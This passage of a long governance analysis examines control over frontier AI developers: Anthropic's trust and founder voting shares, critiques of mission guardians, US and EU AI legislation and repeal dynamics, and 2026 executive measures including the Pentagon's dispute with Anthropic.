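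This second account is more likely to be right. HeadTopics rewrote a CTV News report, so it is a weak source by itself, but thezvi read the prospectus closely and also found one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. The simpler accounts correctly count the seventh director as one of the trust's, but omit that the trustees cannot choose that person alone.

Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies as one because the trust can elect most of its board. The nominating committee limits the trust's power over the board, and according to KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to give a seat on the committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders.

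Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei is releasing models too quickly and should no longer be chief executive. They can appoint three directors who agree with them, and the founders can elect three who support him. What happens next depends on the seventh seat:

- If the seventh director sides with the trustees, the board can dismiss Amodei by four votes to three.
- If the seventh director supports him, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to appoint someone else, and a committee that the founders control would presumably refuse.
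- If the seat is empty, the vote is tied at three to three and he stays.

Amodei would keep his job in two of these three cases because he stays unless a majority votes to dismiss him. Trustees and founders who disagree are like the people at 2 and 8 in the earlier example. The founders cannot remove the trust's directors by themselves either, so neither side can easily replace a seventh director whom the other side likes.

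The trustees' best chance would be a seventh director who changed sides after taking office. Boards normally appoint their own committees by majority vote, so the director might also help the trustees replace the nominating committee, unless the charter protects the founders' seats on it.

### Can investors still remove the trust?

A supermajority of shareholders can probably still end the trust's powers, but outside investors probably can't do it without the founders.

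Several accounts of the prospectus suggest that the override survived. KSL reports that Anthropic planned for the possible disappearance of the Class T share in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Libnanews adds that the share has its own conditions for amendment. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That conclusion is the best evidence that the founders' special share counts in such a vote, since without it they would contribute only their ordinary shares.

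If the Class F share has its usual weight, all other holders together have 49.9% of the votes, so they cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. The founders would need some votes from other holders to reach a supermajority, as the table shows for three possible thresholds.

| Votes required to override the trust | Share of the other holders' votes that the founders would need |
|---|---|
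| Two thirds | About 33% |
| 75% | About 50% |
| 85% | About 70% |

The founders could supply some of the votes needed to override the trust. Financial Express's figures add up to about 1.7bn Class A shares for the seven founders, including some stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes on other people's behalf. Employees' Class E votes would also change the percentages. But outside investors wouldn't need the founders if they could override the trust in a separate vote of Class A holders. Such a vote is unlikely on thezvi's reading, but only the charter's wording can rule it out.

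If that reading is right, the override now mostly protects the founders, who could use it against the trustees with enough support from employees or investors. In 2023 it protected investors from the trustees. It now also gives the trustees some protection, because investors can no longer abolish the trust while the founders support it. The trust can therefore resist outside shareholders better than it can resist the founders who created it.

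### When the founders leave

The founders' special share ends about 18 months after the number of eligible founders falls below three, according to Libnanews. Once there have been fewer than three for 90 days in a row, a further 450 days pass, and then Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the share ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company. The shorter period is more reliable because Libnanews used the final prospectus, whereas the Los Angeles Times commentary appeared three weeks before the listing.

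When the Class F share ends, Class A holders will decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust will keep its own seats if the Class T share still exists. The board will also become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms and one group up for election each year. Companies once commonly used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers.

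If the trust no longer existed by then either, seven directors would be divided into groups of two, two and three, and a hostile investor would have to win at least two annual elections to gain a four-seat majority. If the trust survived, the investor could keep winning elections and still not gain a majority, so the founders' departure would pass most of their power to the trustees, not to the public shareholders.

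### Founder control at other developers

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each, while public investors' shares have one. Someone who owns all the ten-vote shares in such a company has a majority of the votes if those shares make up more than about 9.1% of the total. Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold enough of his shares. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes however many shares they sell, although Business Standard reports that at least three of them must each hold a minimum number of shares.

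Meta also shows how little influence other shareholders have in such a company. The company resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

SpaceX now owns xAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes, so anyone who wants to change who controls xAI must first deal with SpaceX. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and The Straits Times reports that the sale concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands.

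Google DeepMind's leaders have even less formal protection. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of DeepMind and can replace its leaders without anyone else's consent. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

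Zuckerberg could change Meta's release policy in a day, and no coalition of other shareholders could outvote him. Anthropic's chief executive can also change most policies quickly, but a majority of the company's directors could dismiss him, and the founders cannot choose that majority alone.

### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter compare Anthropic's trustees with the directors of OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They call all of them "self-appointed mission guardians", because they choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Their argument has six steps:

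1. Founders appoint guardians because they expect directors chosen by investors to put profit first.
2. Nobody can measure benefit to society as precisely as profit, so a company cannot pay guardians according to how well they serve the mission.
3. Guardians who lack such incentives and answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little.
4. If they do too much, they can harm investors and also set back their own mission.
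5. This has happened at both companies where investors could not dismiss the guardians.
6. An investor override reduces the danger, but it also weakens the guardians.

Fried and Reiter count only three companies with guardians of this kind. They exclude Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have a controlling body with a mission but no outside investors. They also exclude Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which have outside investors, because the missions of their controlling bodies closely match those investors' interests.

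When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years.

In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised counter-boycotts, and an activist investor became involved. The following year, before the licence had expired, Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream there. The directors had tried to end those sales, but their decision led Unilever to make them permanent. In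 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream business into a separate company.

Fried and Reiter say Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, when its £50bn bid for GSK's consumer-health business failed, so the dispute may explain only part of the loss. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

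The case also suggests a different lesson, that the directors may have failed because they were too weak, even though investors could not remove them. Unilever controlled the business, so it could make an agreement they opposed without dismissing them. They had the authority to object but not enough power over operations to prevent the sales.

Fried and Reiter see OpenAI as the other failure, because the attempt to dismiss Altman endangered the investors' money and set back the directors' own mission. Two companies are too few to show how often guardians fail, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted two decades before it broke down publicly. The cases are better evidence that guardians can damage their own cause, which is all the fourth step requires.

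Fried and Reiter published in May 2026, before the founders' share became public. They regarded Anthropic's trustees as only partly insulated because a supermajority of shareholders could dismiss them. If any shareholder override now requires the founders' votes, the trustees are fully insulated from outside investors as long as the founders support them.

### Does an override defeat the protection?

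Trustees with veto power matter most when safety costs the company a lot of money, which is also when shareholders have the strongest reason to remove them. If a trust would lose its powers as soon as it blocked a very profitable model, it would be useless in the cases it was created for. It might fail even without a shareholder vote, because trustees who expected to lose one would avoid blocking the model.

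Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. The size of this effect depends on the threshold. If an override needs 85% of the votes, holders of slightly more than 15% can protect the trust, and some of them might value safety or fear that an override would damage the company's reputation. At 55%, the trust would need the support of holders of slightly more than 45% of the votes.

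Guardians can also fail without any formal override. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review that Fried and Reiter discuss, argues that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will tend to move towards profit whatever their charters require. It calls employees who hold shares "superstakeholders", because they have influence as staff and a financial interest as owners. If a board delays a product, their shares may lose value, and they can threaten to leave in response. The note concludes that this drift may be inevitable.

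OpenAI's staff revolt is consistent with the theory. Anthropic's Class E shares could strengthen or weaken the drift. They give employees a formal vote on some matters, but thezvi reports that the votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. People who plan to give their shares away have less personal interest in the price, but they may still want it to rise so that their donation is larger.

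Removing the override would not solve drift, and it would leave nobody able to correct trustees who made a serious mistake. A high threshold is a reasonable compromise if the votes belong to people with different interests. The founders' 50.1% undermines that compromise because the group the trust most needs to restrain starts with more than half the votes needed to remove it.

Any protection inside one company also has limited value if its competitors have none. Fried and Reiter warn that companies without guardians will take the opportunities that a more cautious company gives up. In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. Shareholders could not vote to abolish a legally required committee, but if the company's founders chose its members, it might do little more than a voluntary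 one. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### Have the founders entrenched themselves?

The Los Angeles Times commentary calls Anthropic's founders' control "designed to be impregnable" and says that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the company warns in its prospectus that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt by shareholders to remove directors. It also warns that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

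Anthropic's defence is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the Class F share earns them no money. This makes it less likely that they want control to get rich, but people can hold on to power for other reasons, including a sincere belief that others would use it less well. Seven people also share the power, but they are friends who left OpenAI together and may agree so often that they act as a single veto player, as in Tsebelis's absorption rule.

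The critics are right that the founders are entrenched against outside shareholders. Before the listing, a large enough group of shareholders could impose changes on the trust without the votes of a special founders' share. After the listing, no group could win a general vote against a united Founder LLC. Levinson and Sachs use the difficulty of creating an arrangement as a baseline for judging how entrenched it is. By that baseline, founder control is much harder to remove than it was to set up, since Anthropic proposed it to shareholders only two months before the listing.

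"Impregnable" is still too strong. The trustees can fill three seats without asking the founders, and a seventh director who agreed with them could give them a majority. The founders could also disagree among themselves. The Los Angeles Times commentary concedes that nobody knows what would happen if the trustees tried to use the board against the founders. A public dispute over the seventh seat would be much better evidence than the charter, particularly if it began before most of the founders had left.

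## Legislation: hard to pass and hard to repeal

A legislature can override a company's charter, including the parts that the founders made hardest to amend. But a bill has to get past veto points too, and until it does, the people who run the AI developers keep deciding what to train and release. Once a law has passed, the same veto points should make it hard to repeal. The record up to December 2026 is better evidence that laws are hard to pass than that they are hard to repeal. The US Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, while the European Union amended its AI Act less than two years after the Act entered into force.

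### The stages a federal bill must survive

A US federal bill must clear every stage below within one two-year Congress, or its supporters have to start again.

| Stage | Who can stop the bill |
|---|---|
| House committee | A chair who never schedules it, or a majority of members |
| House floor | Leaders who give it no time, or a majority of members |
| Senate | A committee, or 41 of the 100 senators if they refuse to end debate |
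| Agreement on one text | Either chamber |
| Signature | The president, unless two thirds of each chamber override him |

Suppose a bill has an 80% chance of passing each of these five stages. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A later repeal bill with the same odds would fail about 67% of the time, leaving the law in place. The stages are not actually independent, since a popular bill tends to do well at all of them, but the example shows how the same procedure can make a law hard to pass and then hard to repeal.

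The number of committees can be an obstacle. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that a single bill on so many subjects could have gone to eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." The safety rules for the largest developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

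The new Congress that meets in January 2027 may not pass AI legislation much faster. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

### Attempts to override the states

The large technology companies have also lobbied Congress for pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, but so far they have failed to get it.

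The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium failed because it lacked majority support, not because of veto points. The bill was going through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so 41 opponents could not have blocked it. By Levinson and Sachs's standard, a proposal that fails for lack of a majority is not evidence of entrenchment.

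By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considers too burdensome. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) pointed out that this would require votes from Democrats in the Senate, so the veto point mattered this time.

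Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but not how people use them. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

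Meanwhile, the states kept legislating. The CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. California enacted a safety law for frontier developers that September, New York did in December, and Illinois did in 2026. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

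The veto points in Congress have only partly protected developers' control over their own decisions, because they helped block both federal regulation and federal attempts to stop the states from regulating. The state laws still leave most decisions to the companies. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not let the state decide what they train or who runs the companies.

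State bills can also fail at veto points. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier safety bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

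### Do state laws help or hinder a federal one?

"The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," said Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). He meant that the state laws differ from one another. The legislators behind each law also don't want Congress to cancel their work. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

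But state laws have also given Congress provisions to copy. California's law and Utah's failed bill both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both place their heaviest duties on developers with about $500m or more in annual revenue. The June draft used the same revenue figure, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same number of operations. All four texts call for published safety plans, and the FRONTIER Act and both state texts also require incident reports. State laws therefore seem to make a federal law easier to write, though they also seem to make it harder for that law to replace the states' own.

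In November 2026 Trahan proposed floor pre-emption as a way around this. State laws would survive if they were more protective than the federal one. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could require reports within 3 days but could not allow 30. Some state laws would be much harder to judge, such as one that set a shorter deadline but covered fewer kinds of incident.

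A federal floor, which states could exceed, would suit Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). It would do less for Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, who wants one standard for all 50 states, because companies could still face a different rule in any state that chose to be stricter.

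Trahan published her proposal about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so the election probably explains her change of approach better than the number of state laws does. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. From January, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, but the bill would still need at least four Republican senators to end debate. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House to override the veto.

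A floor also keeps the rules easier to tighten, because under a freeze Congress would be the only legislature able to respond to a new danger from how developers build models. Fiefia told the panel Keith describes that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### How a law gains defenders

A law can create its own supporters, as Social Security did. Political scientists call this policy feedback. A frontier AI law could gain at least three groups of supporters.

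Auditors would have a financial reason to oppose repeal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. If ten developers each paid $5m per audit, auditors would earn $100m a year, which they would lose if the law were repealed. The developers' compliance staff would also have jobs to protect.

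Developers would have less reason to fight the law once they had adapted to it. Suppose compliance costs a developer $30m to set up and $5m a year to run. Before the law passes, blocking it would save the developer $55m over five years. Once the developer has paid the set-up cost, repeal would save it only $25m over the next five years. The developer might even prefer to keep the law if new competitors had to spend the same $30m to comply.

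This takes time, and opponents can act first. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but postponed its start to June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Companies could already foresee the costs of the original Act, but nobody had yet built a business on it or benefited from its protection. A law may well be easiest to repeal or replace after it passes but before its duties begin.

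There is little direct evidence of feedback from frontier AI laws so far, as California's law took effect only in January 2026. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI developers, praised the FRONTIER Act on the day its sponsors introduced it, so such a law would have organised supporters, but they existed before the law did. Saxena quotes the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo saying that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. Developers that already comply with California's law may expect a similar federal duty to add little burden, which would be policy feedback. Or they may be offering to accept audits in exchange for pre-emption. If they still support audits in a bill that only sets a floor, the first explanation becomes more likely.

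Veto points also protect a law less well than they protect the absence of one, because opponents who cannot repeal a law can still cut the enforcing agency's budget or appoint people who won't use its powers. The think tank Chatham House notes that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models and depend on what developers tell them. If nobody enforces a safety law, companies keep nearly as much freedom as they had before it passed.

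### What the EU changed and what it postponed

Only the European Commission can propose an EU regulation. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote, must then agree on the same text. In the Council, the text normally needs the support of 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35% of the population. The same steps apply to an amendment or a repeal, so even a large majority in Parliament cannot repeal the AI Act unless the Commission proposes the repeal.

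The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law, from April 2021 to August 2024. Its first substantive amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took just over eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. This suggests the Act was not very entrenched relative to how hard it was to create. But the Omnibus was much narrower, and negotiators had a deadline because most duties for "high-risk" AI systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026. A dispute about products that already fall under EU safety law delayed their agreement beyond April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

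The table shows the main changes, as described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Part of the AI Act | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | Postponed the main duties by 16 months, to December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Postponed the main duties to August 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | Gave systems already on the market until December 2026 |
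| Teaching staff about AI | Companies must now support it, not ensure it |
| Machinery | Removed it from the full high-risk rules, with separate rules to follow |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | Banned the use of AI to make them |
| The AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose models | Widened its powers |

Frontier developers gained little from the Omnibus as model makers. Its longest delays apply to high-risk systems, and it did not postpone the separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The AI Office can now also supervise some products that these companies build with their own models.

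Policy feedback would predict this pattern. The duties on model makers were already in force, with an office to supervise them, and most major developers had agreed to follow a voluntary code on how to comply. Those duties stayed in place, while duties that had not yet taken effect were delayed by a year or more. Another plausible explanation is that the model duties fall mostly on a few American companies, whereas the high-risk duties would fall on many European manufacturers and employers, whose governments vote in the Council. Chatham House attributes the EU's broader retreat from strict AI rules to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth.

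The postponed duties will begin without another vote unless the EU amends the Act again. Opponents therefore still have to get past every veto point to stop the duties, although they now know that this can take as little as eight months. Many of the technical standards that companies needed were unfinished, which gave the EU a practical reason for the first postponement. A second would therefore be stronger evidence that the Act is weak.

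### Rules on models and rules on companies

If laws are hard to amend, legislators have good reason to write laws that need amending less often. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators should therefore regulate large AI companies rather than particular models.

Their main example of a rule on models is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of at least $100m. That same month OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Officials would also have had to decide what counts as training, for example whether to include computation used to produce artificial training data.

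Legislators could instead cover models that show dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be worse, because a developer could avoid being covered by not looking for the behaviour.

Their sample law applies to any company that spent more than $1bn on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with bank regulation. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a mistake in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

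Rules on companies can also cover conduct that isn't tied to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a developer that fails to protect a valuable training method from spies, and one that secretly abolishes an internal body meant to prevent such failures. The second example matters most for control within labs, because a developer could legally dissolve its safety committee if the law covered only models.

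Ball and Ramakrishnan show that a threshold based on companies would need revising less often, but not that each revision would be easier. If Congress writes the threshold into a statute, changing $1bn to $2bn takes the same five stages as changing 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Spending thresholds also go out of date. A company that spends $150m a year and doubles its budget annually would pass $1bn after three years, even if it were still far behind the leaders. A very efficient developer might reach the frontier while spending less than $1bn.

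Still, rules on companies are probably the better choice for a legislature as slow as Congress, because a threshold that needs correcting every five years is much safer in its hands than one that needs correcting every year. But these rules may be harder to tighten, since the same few companies would have a lasting interest in the wording.

Recent American bills combine the two approaches. The June draft placed its main duties only on companies that both had more than $500m in annual revenue and had trained the most powerful models.

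### Laws that expire

Legislators can also plan for revision by adding a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The veto points then hinder the law's supporters instead of its opponents. In the earlier example, opponents had to get a repeal through five stages, so the law survived about 67% of the time. With a sunset clause, supporters have to get a renewal through the same stages, so the law survives only about 33% of the time.

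The June draft had an unusual sunset clause, under which its transparency and audit requirements would have expired after three years, along with its freeze on state laws. Companies that wanted to keep the freeze would have had a reason to support renewing the audits, and safety advocates would have had to weigh keeping the audits against letting states regulate again. The two sides could have struck a bargain, but either could also have let everything expire if it preferred state rules or no rules at all.

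A review date is weaker than an expiry date. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the law periodically and report on it, but legislators do not have to fix the problems it reports. The law stays in force whatever the report finds, so opponents cannot end it by blocking a renewal.

Delegated powers make revision easier by reducing the number of bodies that must agree. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone can change the computing threshold for the most closely supervised models, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The FRONTIER Act would delegate more of the technical work to competing organisations, which the government would license to check developers' safety measures. The government would let these organisations improve their methods and revoke the licence of any that did poor work. An earlier proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*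 (Ball, 2025), would let developers choose whether to join such a system and would protect those that joined from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

The main objection is that making a law easier to update also makes it easier to weaken. The Omnibus gave the Commission the power to limit the AI Act where other EU laws contain equivalent rules for a particular industry. The Commission could use it to remove duplication or to give in to industry pressure. Licensed checkers could compete by being lenient, and a government that sympathised with the developers might never revoke a licence. Companies can also afford to lobby at every review and renewal, whereas the public may take notice only after an accident.

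Legislators could respond by making rules easier to revise in one direction only. For instance, they could let an agency add safety tests on its own but require a new law to remove one. The agency could then act quickly on a new danger, but developers might spend years running a test that even the agency knew was useless.

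## State control by executive order, contract and ownership

A president who cannot get an AI bill through Congress can still gain some control over developers by using existing security laws, setting conditions on government purchases, limiting access to chips and electricity, or acquiring shares. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to shut Anthropic out of government work, ordered it to withdraw two models and discussed taking a stake in OpenAI. A later president could cancel most of these measures in a day. But control depends on developers recognizing the government's authority, and when one developer obeys an order, it becomes harder for the next to question that authority.

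### Four routes that need no new law

Security laws often outlast the crisis that produced them. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. It let the Act's wage and price controls lapse in 1953, but it has repeatedly renewed the president's power to make companies fill government orders first. Congress struggles to take such powers back because it usually needs the president's signature. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. The courts can also check the president, as in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime.

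A government can also refuse to buy from a developer, as any customer can. The refusal becomes a form of control when the developer can't afford to lose the sale, or when officials tell the government's other suppliers to avoid the developer too. Purchasing conditions tend to last once officials write them into standard contracts, because each supplier that accepts them makes it harder for the next one to refuse.

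The government decides which advanced chips companies may export, and a new data centre needs permits and a grid connection. A growing developer keeps needing approvals, which gives officials many chances to add conditions. Officials have less influence if the company stops expanding, and they have little say over what it trains on chips it already has.

A government that owns enough voting shares can choose directors, and even a single share can carry a veto if the company's charter provides for one. Shares are easy to sell, but a government may not want to sell while the price is rising. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Trump boasted that the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel was worth over $60bn, up from $8.9bn in 2025.

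### The ratchet thesis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grows like a ratchet. In a war or a depression, people demand action and officials take new powers. Afterwards officials give up some of these powers but not all, so the government enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one.

Higgs's explanation is partly about interests, since a new agency has staff and clients who will defend it. Courts also create a precedent when they approve an emergency measure. He puts most weight on beliefs, because people who have lived with a measure come to see it as normal. He is more concerned with the powers a government holds than with how much it spends. For example, a 1917 law on trading with the enemy stayed in force after the First World War, and President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close every bank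 in the country.

Critics can point to large retreats, such as the fall in US federal spending from more than 40% of GDP in 1944 to about 11% by 1948, close to its 1940 level of about 10%. It is also hard to know what would have happened without a war. If the government in the example had been gaining one power a year before a five-year war, the same trend would have brought it to 15 without the war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state, relative to its economy, than the United States did. Another explanation, from the economist Tyler Cowen's *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2009), is that railways, mass communication and large-scale production made big government feasible.

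The depression of the 1890s is an exception in Higgs's own history. It did little to expand the federal government, which he attributes to leaders who didn't believe in intervening. That explanation makes his thesis more plausible but harder to test, because a historian can be tempted to infer what leaders believed from what they did.

### What the government gave back in nuclear power

The US government built the first nuclear weapons under wartime powers. Congress turned the government's control into a legal monopoly only after the war, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and then loosened the monopoly in stages.

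| Power | Under the 1946 Act | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Owning power reactors | Government only | Licensed companies could own them from 1954 |
| Owning enriched uranium and plutonium | Government only | Companies could lease them from 1954 and own them under licence from 1964 |
| Enriching uranium | Government only | The government sold its enrichment business in 1998 |
| Licensing private reactors | Little to license | The government gained this power in 1954 and kept it |
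| Keeping weapons-related information secret | Automatic | Companies gained some access in 1954, but the secrecy remained |
| Owning nuclear weapons | Government only | No change |

The history of US nuclear power fits the ratchet fairly well. The government gave up ownership of reactors after 8 years, fuel after 18 and enrichment after 52, but it kept the weapons, the secrecy and the power to license. It even had to encourage companies to take its place. They would not build reactors without protection from liability for accidents, so Congress limited that liability in 1957.

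A weakness of the test is that there is no earlier level of regulation to compare with, because nobody had split a uranium atom before 1938. Governments would probably have licensed reactors even if scientists had discovered fission in peacetime. The survival of licensing also does not prove that it is entrenched, since most people would presumably vote for it again.

In the nuclear industry, Congress was far more willing to give up government ownership than the government's power to refuse approval. If AI follows the same pattern, a public stake in a developer may be easier to reverse than a power to approve its models. But when the Atomic Energy Act passed in 1946, the government already owned nearly everything the law reserved for it, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. A government that took over a developer would have to compensate its shareholders.

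### The measures of 2026

The Trump administration's measures differ greatly in how firm their legal basis is. The table shows where each one stood in late November 2026.

| Measure | Legal basis | Who can end it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to all agencies to stop using Anthropic (February) | Presidential instruction | The president or the courts | A judge ruled it unlawful in August |
| First "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Pentagon or the courts | The same judge ruled it unlawful |
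| Second designation | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The Pentagon or the courts | An appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Block on two Anthropic models | None reported | The administration | Lifted |
| Limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | None reported | The administration, or OpenAI by refusing | OpenAI complied |
| Review of models before release (June) | The president's general authority | Any president | In place, voluntary |
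| White House Accord (September) | None | Any company, by leaving | In place, voluntary |
| Demand for incident reports (October) | None stated | The president | In place, with no stated penalty |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200m over two years. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

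On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

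The ban on contractors was much more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of its contract. The contract was worth at most $100m a year, an amount Anthropic earned about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose computers Anthropic uses to run its models, all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban, taken literally, could have cut off most of Anthropic's compute.

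Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government had by then stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the Pentagon installed it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but she objected to the much broader penalties.

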